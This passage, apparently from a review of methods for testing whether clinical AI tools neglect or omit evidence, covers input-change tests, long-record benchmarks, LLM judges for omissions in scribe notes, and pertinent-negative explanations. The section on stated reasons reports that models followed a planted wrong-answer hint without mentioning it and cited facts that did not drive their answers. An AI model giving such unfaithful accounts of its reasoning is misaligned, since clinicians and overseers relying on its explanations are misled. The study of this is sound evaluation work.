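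In some cases the models probably reported the finding because the edit had left the lesion visible. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images were edited, reviewed 36 of the erasures and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they judged clear, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The problem therefore remains when the failed edits are excluded, but this estimate rests on very few images.

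About half of the questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, so "yes" could still be correct if the image showed a second one. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it on 38% to 54% of the erased images.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames. Both frames in a pair came from the same video, but only one showed a polyp. On these pairs, the trained model did no better than the original model. A model trained on edited images could therefore pass an input-change test while still neglecting the image, so testers also need pairs of unedited images.

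### New findings and old conclusions

In hospital, evidence arrives over days, and a tool may have to revise its earlier conclusions. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested whether models do this, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At each point in a patient's stay, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours.

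The model's earlier estimate and the patient's condition normally change together, so the researchers varied them separately. They first held the earlier estimate fixed and edited the breathing measurements. The model, Qwen3-8B, mostly adjusted its estimate in the right direction. Strong signs of deterioration raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, and equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. Repeating information the model already had changed the estimate by less than one point, so the model was responding to what the new measurements meant and not just to extra text.

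The researchers then held the measurements fixed and changed the earlier estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, an effect as large as that of strong evidence of recovery. A patient who has improved could therefore keep a high risk score largely because the tool gave a high score the day before.

A model can reasonably give some weight to an earlier estimate, because the estimate may reflect information that is no longer shown. Here the researchers had made the number up, but the model could not have detected that. Unedited cases provide better evidence of harm. In those, the model's own earlier estimate made the new one less accurate 46% of the time and more accurate 30%. Seven other models showed the same tendency. All eight were fairly small, and Qwen3-8B was close to guessing at this task even without an earlier estimate.

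*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tracked models' diagnoses as the models gathered facts one step at a time. In 272 of the 330 steps where a model with a wrong diagnosis received a new fact, its diagnosis was still wrong afterwards. Some of those facts may not have been enough to correct the diagnosis, so the figure is an upper limit on how often the models neglected decisive evidence.

### Evidence buried in long records

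Testers can check whether a model misses evidence because a record is long by asking the same question twice, once with the full record and once with only the relevant passages. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,500 decisions drawn from the records of 976 pregnancies. The correct answers came from textbooks and clinical guidelines. The full records averaged about 31,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and 479 laboratory results.

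All 17 models did worse with the full record than with selected passages, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. Since each model faced the same decision both times, a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the drop. However, selecting the passages also indicates which facts matter, so the comparison measures finding, choosing and combining evidence together. The models were also small or fast versions, and larger ones may have a smaller drop.

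Length alone doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 96.4% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% on the longest quarter. Llama-Poro-2-70B fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded the input length it supported. The remedy would be a model that accepts longer inputs rather than a better prompt.

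Position may matter as well as length. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy on hospital records ranged from 59.5% to 37.6%, depending on where in the record the answer was. But facts from different parts of a record answer different questions, and some of those questions may be harder. A proper test would move the same fact to different places in the same record, as the pneumonia example does with the typed allergy.

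### What a model writes about its reasons

A tool's account of what it considered may not show what influenced its output, although asking for one is faster and easier than running the tool dozens of times. Suppose its note includes "allergy history reviewed". A language model generates that phrase, like the rest of the note, as a likely continuation of the text, and notes of this kind often contain it. The phrase could therefore appear whether or not the letter influenced the prescription.

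*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. When asked about images that had never been attached, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The commercial models that Gurram and colleagues later tested did much better when given a grey image, although their instructions also let them ask for a better one.

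Researchers must change the input to test whether a model ignored evidence that it did receive. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to answer, list up to five steps of reasoning, and copy the exact words of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then replaced those words with "REDACTED", one step at a time, and ran the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

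The other 90% may still have had some influence. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same answer, so this is partly the malaria problem again, and the researchers describe single deletions as a lower bound. They also can't rule out an effect of the odd-looking replacement word. But the result shows that a citation in the model's reasoning is a poor guide to whether the answer would change without the cited fact.

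In another experiment, the same researchers added a line to each question saying that one wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. So a model's list of reasons can also leave out what led to its answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's explanations mention the facts that influence its answers. For 30 medical exam questions, they had a language model rewrite the question without one fact, so that it still read naturally. They collected 50 answers to each version and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Then they counted how often the explanations mentioned that fact.

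One question described a young woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but its explanations never mentioned this and almost always mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had little effect. Across all the questions, the correlation between a fact's effect and how often explanations mentioned it was 0.30 for Claude and 0.34 for GPT-4o, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both estimates are very uncertain, and both models date from 2024.

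Stated reasons are still useful as predictions to test. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes that if a system names a condition as decisive, changing that condition should change its decision. For example, if it rejects a patient from a clinical trial because her cancer is not at stage IV, it should accept her when her record is changed to stage IV. This test can show that a stated reason did not affect the decision, but it covers only the conditions that the system names. The pneumonia tool would name the fever, the X-ray and the white cell count, so a tester who changed only those would never check whether the letter affected the decision.

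## Checking an output against a list of expected facts

Input-change tests take many runs and cover only the evidence the tester chose to change. A hospital that produces thousands of AI-written notes needs a check it can run on every one. A common choice is an LLM judge, a language model that compares another system's output with its source and looks for errors. LLM judges are fairly good at finding false statements, but when simply asked whether anything is missing, they often do little better than guessing. They do better when they work from a fact list, which is drawn from the source alone and contains the facts the output should reflect.

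### Why the open question works badly

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on an easy version of this problem. The researchers took poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code, deleted about a tenth of the lines, and showed 14 models both the original and the shortened text. The models had to list the missing lines, which a short conventional program could do without error. The score, F1, combines the share of the missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. On the code changes, no model scored above 40%.

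The researchers also tried inserting lines instead of deleting them. Three models scored about 99% at finding the inserted lines in the poems and at least 86% in the code. The same models scored between 30% and 74% at finding deleted lines in the poems and between 29% and 36% in the code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from other positions in a text. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, has no position in the text for the model to attend to. When the researchers put a "missing line" mark at each gap, the three models' average score rose from about 48% to 66%. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the marks also showed where the missing lines had been and how many there were.

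Those models date from early 2025, so their scores don't reliably show what current models can do. But the test was much easier than checking a clinical note. A note paraphrases its source, and a good note leaves out most of what the patient said. A judge therefore has to decide which omissions matter, usually without a complete version to compare the note against.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models correct wrong and missing entries in answer keys. Each of 240 keys listed the words that can express a certain meaning. The researchers added two wrong words or removed two right ones, then asked a model to correct the key. Two small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A model with 72 billion parameters restored 37.5%, but it also added more words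 of every kind. When the key was already complete, it added an average of more than five words that the reference dictionary did not support, compared with about one for the smaller models. Some of those words may be real synonyms that the dictionary lacks.

GPT-5.1, a stronger model, did the same on a task without that ambiguity. The task gave it 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to list every word that fits the rule. GPT-5.1 restored 64% of the missing words but also added words to 54% of the keys that were already complete, a difference of about 9 percentage points that could be due to chance. It removed 94% of the planted additions and also removed words from 64% of the correct keys, a difference of 30 points.

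A reviewer must think of a missing word before they can restore it. Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at judging candidates than at listing them. On the same sets of 15 words, four models scored between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged each word separately, but between 0.26 and 0.48 when they had to list all the words that fit. GPT-5.1 almost closed this gap when it had time to reason, but that task had an exact rule for checking each word, and there is no such rule for what belongs in a clinical note.

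### Clinical notes with known gaps

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three audits that Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all the scribes' errors. The same team ran a census of 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. The largest group of failures concerned allergies and medicines that were missing or wrongly recorded. The share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict a standard the team applied.

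To test whether LLM judges can find omissions, the researchers needed notes in which a known fact was certainly missing. Clinicians' notes could not serve as the answer key, because they have gaps too. The researchers checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of mock consultations against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The exact counts matter less than the finding that no note was a reliable standard, because an AI auditor with strict instructions made the counts and the notes in one collection were brief by design.

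The team therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. In three further checks, language models looked for facts that the transcript did not support, facts too trivial to include, and facts that could only have come from elsewhere. The researchers then used the list to correct the clinician's note and produce a clean version. People had already listed the facts in 27 consultations that the team wrote itself, and the automatic lists contained 646 of the 650 facts they found.

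Removing a fact was harder than expected because many facts were repeated within a note. Of the 1,791 facts that the researchers located in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. Two models from different developers checked each newly edited note, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed. The researchers discarded the others, which failed mostly because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. They also deliberately made notes that kept a fragment or a full restatement of the fact.

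The main test set contained 293 notes with one omission, 202 notes with one added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes. Most of the omissions came from this careful procedure, but the added and altered statements came from an earlier version of the benchmark. This difference in origin probably does not explain the results, because the gap between the two kinds of error grew slightly when the researchers counted only the new omissions.

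### Eight judges and the remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a simple LLM judge, covering every combination of three two-way choices. The prompt either asked only whether the transcript supported the note or also asked whether anything important was missing. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either ran the judge once or combined its answers from eight runs.

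They first measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the clean version of the same note, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

The score of 0.63 overstates how well the judges would do in practice, where there is no clean version to compare with. Judging one note at a time, the version that had scored 0.63 flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that chance could explain. Two other versions flagged more than 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. False statements were much easier to detect. On a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled false statements, the best version caught 51.3% of them at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

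The usual ways of improving a judge did not produce a usable detector, which the researchers defined as one that beats chance with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Asking about missing information, using a score, and combining eight answers each raised the paired score for omissions by only 0.04 to 0.05 on average.

Changing the wording helped in one case. The researchers' company already used a judge whose prompt stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that statement lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, so the improvement was real, but the false-alarm rate was still above the 10% limit.

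The researchers also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. Its best rewrite of the simple judge's prompt gained 7.3 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but only 0.4 points on 47 new ones. A hospital that tuned a prompt on a few dozen of its own notes could easily mistake a similar gain for a real improvement.

All these results come from one family of OpenAI models, run without reasoning. A Gemini model given two of the same prompts also did much better on false statements than on omissions. With one of the prompts, however, it flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and no more than 3.6% of the clean ones. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so either the model or the extra reasoning may explain why its result differed from the OpenAI models' results. The open question may therefore become more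 useful as judges improve. People may not show the same imbalance, since the doctors who reviewed drafted messages missed omissions and false statements about equally often.

### Turning one question into many

The method that worked best at naming missing facts replaces the open question with a series of closed ones. It has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically relevant facts, about 39 per consultation. Because it never sees the note, gaps in the note can't influence the list.
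2. Another model removes facts that are duplicated or that the transcript does not support. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A fact is critical if leaving it out could change what a clinician does or put the patient at risk, and the written guide gives a drug allergy as an example.
3. The judge looks for each remaining fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent. The software then checks the absent ones again.
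4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Suppose an AI system summarises the record of the woman with pneumonia and leaves out her allergy. A judge given the open question would have to reread the record and work out what is missing from the summary. With a fact list, the judge only has to check whether the summary mentions her severe reaction to penicillin.

Step 4 flags a note if any critical fact is absent, which detects many more omissions than flagging notes that contain a low share of the expected facts. One missing fact out of 38 hardly changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On part of the test set, flagging notes with a low share detected 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any absent critical fact detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same answers. The researchers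 thought of this rule after seeing those answers, which could have made it look better than it is, but it detected 27.8% of the omissions they had not used to devise it.

Fox and colleagues also tested which part of the method helps. On the paired measure, a judge that gave one overall score improved from 0.57 to 0.63 when it had the fact list, and to 0.70 when it also had time to reason. A simpler version of the pipeline, in which the judge answered separately for each fact but there was no grading, reached 0.79. So most of the improvement comes from having the judge answer separately for each fact. When it gave one overall score, it used only four different values for 198 notes, even with the list.

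The prompt-rewriting program independently produced a similar method. One of its prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, all within a single answer. This prompt did poorly at first because the judge wasn't allowed to reason, so it couldn't carry out the instructions. When the researchers allowed reasoning, the judge gave at least 90% of the clean notes a perfect 10. They could then flag any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

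| | Four-step pipeline | Single long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection rate, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 notes, 300 of which have an omission, the pipeline would correctly flag about 74 and wrongly flag about 19 of the other 700. The long prompt would correctly flag about 111 and wrongly flag about 43, so it would find 37 more omissions but also raise 24 more false alarms. About 80% of the pipeline's flags would be right, compared with 72% of the prompt's.

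A doctor can check one of the pipeline's flags quickly because it identifies a specific omission, such as an allergy to clindamycin that the note does not record. With only a score of 9, she has to reread the note against the transcript, which could take longer than the drafting software saved. Detecting the extra omissions may not be worthwhile if she stops reading carefully after a few false alarms.

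A doctor should be only a little reassured when either method leaves a note unflagged. Of all the notes, 30% had an omission. The pipeline would miss 226 of the 300 omissions, so about 25% of the 907 notes it didn't flag would still have one. For the long prompt, the figure is about 22%.

The pipeline is also poor at finding false statements, because an invented sentence doesn't remove anything from the fact list. On the paired measure for added or altered statements, it scored 0.66, well below all eight simple judges, while the long prompt scored 0.98. A hospital using the pipeline would also need an ordinary LLM judge.

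### Real notes

Each test note had one planted error, but a real note may leave out several facts. Fox and colleagues ran both methods, with their rules unchanged, on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. The team's census had found an omission in 87 of these notes and no error in the other 174.

The detection rate rose to 51.7% for the pipeline and 85.1% for the long prompt, but the false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. At those rates, in 1,000 notes, 300 of which have omissions, the pipeline would raise 155 correct flags and 157 false alarms, and the prompt would raise 255 correct flags and 309 false alarms. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed or excluded as too minor, so the actual false-alarm rates are probably lower.

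The rules failed to transfer because real notes are less complete. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 absent facts in each real note, compared with 1.1 in each test note. Many real notes without a verified error also scored below 10 on the long prompt. When the researchers lowered the prompt's threshold to suit the real notes, the prompt detected 32.2% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They did not adjust the pipeline in the same way, so nobody knows how well it would perform on real notes at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Any hospital that adopts either method would have to set the threshold on a sample of its own notes that clinicians had already checked.

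The pipeline's flags were still informative. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it identified the same missing fact as the census. The count of 34 is approximate because the researchers matched facts by their wording.

### Learning importance from past summaries

Every fact-list method needs a way to decide which facts matter. Fox and colleagues used a written guide. Lin and colleagues explain that an earlier method, MED-OMIT, weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated diagnosis. This weighting would work poorly for the penicillin letter, which changes the treatment but not the diagnosis of pneumonia.

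OmitEHR, a system built by Lin and colleagues, learns which information is important from what clinicians included in past discharge summaries. The researchers collected the notes and the clinician-written discharge summary from each of 5,000 hospital admissions. A language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes as absent from that admission's summary, indirectly related to it or directly included in it. A smaller model then learned to predict from the notes alone which sentences a clinician's summary would reflect. It used each sentence's words, its position in the record, how often it was repeated and the type of note it was in.

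To check a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100. An LLM judge looks for each one in the summary and reports those it can't find. The judge does the same amount of work for a long record as for a short one. A check took 18 to 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13, depending on the judge. Using an LLM to rate the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much.

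Two clinicians then reviewed the results for 25 AI-written summaries. For each summary, they saw the top ten omissions from OmitEHR and the top ten from a system that used an LLM to rate importance.

| Of 250 suggested omissions | OmitEHR | LLM rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

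OmitEHR clearly made better suggestions overall, although the two systems' top suggestions were about equally good. The result shows how often AI-written summaries leave out something that clinicians consider important. It may overstate that frequency somewhat, because the clinicians saw only suggested omissions. Without control sentences that the summary already covered or that plainly did not matter, we cannot tell how readily the clinicians would have confirmed any sentence they were shown.

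The study does not give a detection rate, because nobody searched the full records for omissions that OmitEHR had missed. An admission had about 580 sentences, and more than a third counted as important under the broad definition used for training, so a limit of 100 sentences must leave out many of them. On average, the top 100 included 52% of the important sentences. A separate version learned only from sentences directly included in the summary, and its top 100 contained 78.5% of such sentences.

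A model trained on past summaries also learns the habits of the people who wrote them. If clinicians rarely mention allergies in this kind of summary because the record has another place for them, the model will learn to rank allergies low. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may not contain everything important. They also used only notes from the current admission, so a letter from eleven years ago would not have been ranked.

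### Can the list itself be complete?

If the list leaves out a fact, the check can't flag an output for ignoring it. The automatic lists recovered 646 of 650 human-written facts, which is encouraging, but the consultations were short and written by the researchers themselves, and the result covers only lists that had already passed the automatic checks. The human lists also left out 13 important facts that the automatic lists contained, spread across 7 of 30 consultations.

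Facts were harder to extract from recorded speech. The first instructions produced lists with serious faults for 19 of 57 recorded mock consultations, partly because the model presented garbled speech as definite facts. After Fox and colleagues corrected the instructions, the input and the rules for repairing lists, 4 of the 57 still failed. Their study did not test hospital records with years of notes and scans, which would probably be harder still.

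A longer list is not a simple remedy, because a good note leaves some facts out. The researchers tried a basic method that listed about 62 facts per consultation, kept the weak ones and flagged any note that did not cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

The list must also come from material that the tool under test could have missed. If the model that writes the list receives the same typed text as the pneumonia tool, and neither can open scans, the allergy will be missing from both the list and the output, and the check won't detect the omission. To catch it, the hospital would need to build the list from the original documents.

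### Who decides what is critical

The pipeline flags a note only for critical facts, so its results depend on which facts the grader labels critical. When the rule also covered facts graded as supporting, the detection rate rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 35.7%.

Without a written guide, models draw the line in different places. The grades of two models working without one had an agreement of only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the guide, agreement between two models from different developers was 0.66. The comparison is imperfect because both the models and the facts differed, but it suggests that a hospital should write down its own standard before using such a system.

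Clinicians disagree too. Without seeing the pipeline's grades, a physician on the research team graded ten facts that had triggered a flag. The physician considered all ten clinically important but rated only one as critical, then raised that to six after reconsidering them with more context. A clinician from outside the team applied the guide to 12 findings from the census, matched its grades on nine and differed by one step on the other three. In the OmitEHR study, the two clinicians agreed on 72% of the suggestions. When they rejected one, it was usually because the information was not important enough.

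Some of this disagreement will remain whatever the method, because what belongs in a note depends on who will read it. A pharmacist and a physiotherapist, for example, need different facts from the same record. A flag therefore works best when it names the missing fact and lets the reader decide whether the note should include it.

### Facts that survive somewhere else

Both of Fox and colleagues' methods almost always failed when a note was missing the main statement of a fact but still stated the fact elsewhere. Of the 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the long prompt flagged four. Without these notes, the detection rates rise to about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the prompt.

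Not flagging these notes can be reasonable for some readers and some facts, because the fact was still there. A doctor who reads a one-page note from top to bottom loses little. But the researchers point out that in 55 of the 61 cases they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so only someone who read the whole note would be sure to find it. The woman with pneumonia faces this risk, because prescribing software that reads only the allergy field would miss the statement, as would a pharmacist who checks only that part of the record.

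The researchers suggest checking each section of a note against the facts that belong there, but they have not tested this. It would also require judging where each fact should go, and it could produce many false alarms when clinicians use the headings loosely.

### Does the benchmark favour the method?

The team made its test notes by listing the facts in a transcript and removing one. The pipeline also lists the facts in a transcript, then checks the note for each one, and it used the same model to extract the facts as the team had used to build the answer key. It might therefore do well because its lists resemble the ones behind the test, rather than because it is good at finding what clinicians would call omissions.

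Fox and colleagues give several replies. The basic recipe with 62 facts used different prompts and a different model for extraction, and it did as well as the pipeline on the paired measure, so shared prompts or a shared model probably don't explain the result. But the recipe also works from a list of facts, so it can't show that the benchmark is fair to methods that don't.

The team also asked a physician to review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which system. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. However, the physician was one of the researchers and had designed the instruments, and ten disagreements are a small sample.

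The results on real scribe notes are better evidence, because nobody had planted the omissions there. The pipeline often found the same omission as the census, and the long prompt still beat the simple judge after the researchers reset its threshold. But the same team ran the census and works for a company that sells AI evaluation tools. The team has published its prompts, test notes and most of its results, so others can check the work. The most useful next test would be to have clinicians with no connection to the team read transcripts and notes and mark what they consider missing, then count how many of those omissions each method finds.

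OmitEHR gives some outside support to the general approach, but it has a similar problem. Its ranking model learned from GPT-5-mini's labels and beat an LLM judge when the researchers scored both against labels of the same kind. Against clinicians' labels for 300 sentences, the LLM judge did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. The clinicians' review of the 25 summaries is therefore better evidence for OmitEHR.

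### Mentioned but not used

A fact list shows whether an output mentions a fact. That is enough for a summary, but a recommendation also has to take the fact into account. Suppose the pneumonia tool writes "penicillin allergy noted" and still recommends amoxicillin. The check passes because the output mentions the allergy, even though the tool ignored it when choosing the drug.

A hospital can partly close this gap by listing the expected consequence alongside the fact, for example that the patient should not receive a penicillin. An output that recommends amoxicillin would then fail the check. Someone still has to know in advance what each fact should change, and only an input-change test can show whether the fact was the reason for a correct recommendation.

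## Displays that show absent, unused and contrary evidence

Even if a hospital tests the pneumonia tool and checks its notes against fact lists, the doctor may still see only a recommendation for amoxicillin and three bars. A better display could also list things whose absence supported the recommendation, relevant evidence that had no measured effect on it, and evidence against it.

The system may have recommended amoxicillin partly because the woman's allergy field was blank. If a recorded penicillin allergy would have changed the recommendation, the screen could show the line "Recommended partly because no allergy is recorded". A doctor who reads that may ask the woman about allergies or open the scanned documents.

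If the tool ignored the scanned letter, the letter is relevant evidence with no measured effect. In an earlier version of the example, the letter was evidence against the output because it lowered amoxicillin's score from 90 to 80, though this was too little to change the recommendation. A chart that shows only supporting evidence would still leave it out.

### Pertinent negatives

Doctors report a missing sign or symptom when it helps to settle a diagnosis, and they call it a pertinent negative. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu.

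Their method produces similar explanations for neural networks. It looks for pertinent positives, a minimal set of input features that would give the same classification on their own. It also looks for pertinent negatives, a minimal set of absent features that would change the classification if added.

To find pertinent negatives, the software starts with the input $x_0$ and searches for the addition $\delta$ that minimises

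$$c\,f(x_0,\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The function $f$ measures whether the original class still wins after the addition:

$$f(x_0,\delta)=\max\{\text{score of original class}-\text{best score of any other class},\;-\kappa\}.$$

Suppose a model gives flu 0.7 and pneumonia 0.3, so $f$ is 0.4. If adding sputum and chills reverses the scores, the difference becomes −0.4. The constant $\kappa$ sets a floor for $f$. With $\kappa=0.1$, that floor is −0.1, so the search gains nothing by adding symptoms once pneumonia leads by 0.1.

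The next two terms penalise large additions. The one with the subscript 1 also pushes most of the possible changes to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. The last term keeps the altered input realistic. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild typical inputs. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so they receive a larger penalty. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the relative weights of the terms.

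The search for pertinent positives is similar, but it keeps only part of the input, and that part alone must give the original class. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent positives were strokes that looked like a 3. The pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the digit into a 5.

A pertinent negative, such as the missing line, supports the answer "3", whereas evidence against that answer would be something in the image that lowers the score for 3. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider such contrary evidence secondary, because a person who asks why the model chose 3 wants to know what supports that choice. But a doctor who has to approve a prescription needs to know whether the choice is right, so contrary evidence matters at least as much as supporting evidence.

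The method also needs a value that means "nothing here". In the digit images, that value is a black pixel. A medical record often has no such value, because a blank allergy field may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. The display should therefore read "no allergy recorded" rather than "no allergy".

The search can find only absences that affect the model's output. If the pneumonia tool can't open scans, adding a scanned letter to another patient's record won't change its recommendation, so the absence of such a letter will never appear as a pertinent negative.

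### Neurons that respond to absent concepts

Networks can also represent absences internally. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron, one of a network's basic computing units, as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires a positive signal from another source to keep the neuron active, and a negative connection from whatever detects the concept to suppress the neuron when the concept appears.

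The researchers trained a small network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. Every image also had between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours, chosen in the same way for both classes, so only the green pixel distinguished the classes. After training, red and blue pixels raised the network's output for "no green pixel" and green pixels lowered it, as in the arrangement just described.

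The researchers then applied Integrated Gradients to an image without a green pixel. The method attributed the classification to the red and blue pixels, although these appear in both classes and can't explain it. It did not reveal the role of green because it divides credit among the parts of the image, none of which was green. Searching for the image patches that activate the output most strongly also fails because those patches contain no green.

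Hesse and colleagues propose a change to each technique:

- **Non-target attribution** keeps the same output but calculates the attribution on images from other classes. When the researchers explained the "no green pixel" output on an image that did contain one, the green pixel received a negative score.
- **Feature visualisation through minimisation** looks for the inputs that activate a neuron least. For the "no green pixel" output, these contained green.

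For the pneumonia tool, a developer could calculate attributions for amoxicillin on the records of patients with a penicillin entry. If the entry lowers amoxicillin's score, a blank field in another record probably helps raise it.

Larger networks encode absences too. The researchers tested three networks trained on ordinary photographs. For each unit (a neuron or group of neurons), they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In ResNet-50, one of the three networks, average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with a random patch and to 0.03 with a patch chosen because it activated the unit least. In several examples, features of one dog breed suppressed units that helped identify a similar breed.

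In an experiment on skin lesions, researchers added a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They used a standard training penalty to stop the model from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The model still treated a missing patch as evidence of cancer, and it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when the researchers added patches to them. Extending the penalty to non-target attributions raised this to 43%, still far below the 88% it achieved on malignant lesions without patches, so some dependence on the missing patch remained.

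Non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation required in that experiment, and the amount grows with the number of classes. Attributions can also be noisy, so a negative score does not prove that a model encodes an absence. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the technique may work differently in a language model that reads patient records.

### Using an absence is different from neglecting a presence

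An ordinary heat map may show nothing about green pixels whether a model relies on their absence or ignores them. An input-change test can distinguish the two cases, because adding a green pixel changes the output only if the model relies on its absence.

The pneumonia tool could both use the blank allergy field and ignore the letter that contradicts it. The line "no allergy recorded" would then correctly describe what the tool relied on, but it would mislead a doctor who took it to mean that the patient has no allergy.

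### A list of relevant but unused evidence

To show the letter itself, software could compare a fact list with the facts that had a measured influence. Let $F$ be the facts that should affect this decision, $\Delta_e$ the change in the output when testers remove fact $e$, and $\tau$ the smallest change they can distinguish from chance. The relevant but unused facts are then

$$U=\{e\in F:\ |\Delta_e|<\tau\}.$$

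Suppose the fact list $F$ contains the fever, the X-ray, the white cell count and the penicillin reaction, and only the first three affect the recommendation. $U$ then contains only the penicillin reaction, which the screen could show with a link to the scanned letter. Irrelevant entries also have no effect, but they don't appear because they were never in $F$.

The result is reliable only if the fact list covers the scans and the software removes every mention of a fact at once when measuring its effect. Even then, the software would miss a fact that changed the output too little, unless it compared each effect with the change that experts required.

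The number of runs required is another obstacle. Fox and colleagues' lists contained an average of 39 facts. Testing each fact with 20 runs, plus 20 runs for the full record, takes 800 runs for one patient. Limiting the list to five critical facts reduces this to 120. A display that requires much less computation could use the tool's log to show what it never received, for example "14 scanned documents not read". This would direct the doctor to the scans, but it wouldn't reveal evidence that the tool received and ignored.

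A list of relevant but unused evidence is still a proposal. The user experiments described below do not test it, because they showed people evidence that a system had used or cited. A trial should look closely at cases where the list is empty, because doctors might take "no unused evidence found" as permission to stop looking, as some people do when software leaves a mammogram unmarked.

### Evidence for and against each option

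A more radical change is to stop giving a single recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that most decision support gives an answer and then justifies it, which encourages people to fixate on that answer and gives them little help if they disagree. He proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the user chooses a hypothesis and the software provides evidence for and against it, regardless of how likely the software rates that hypothesis.

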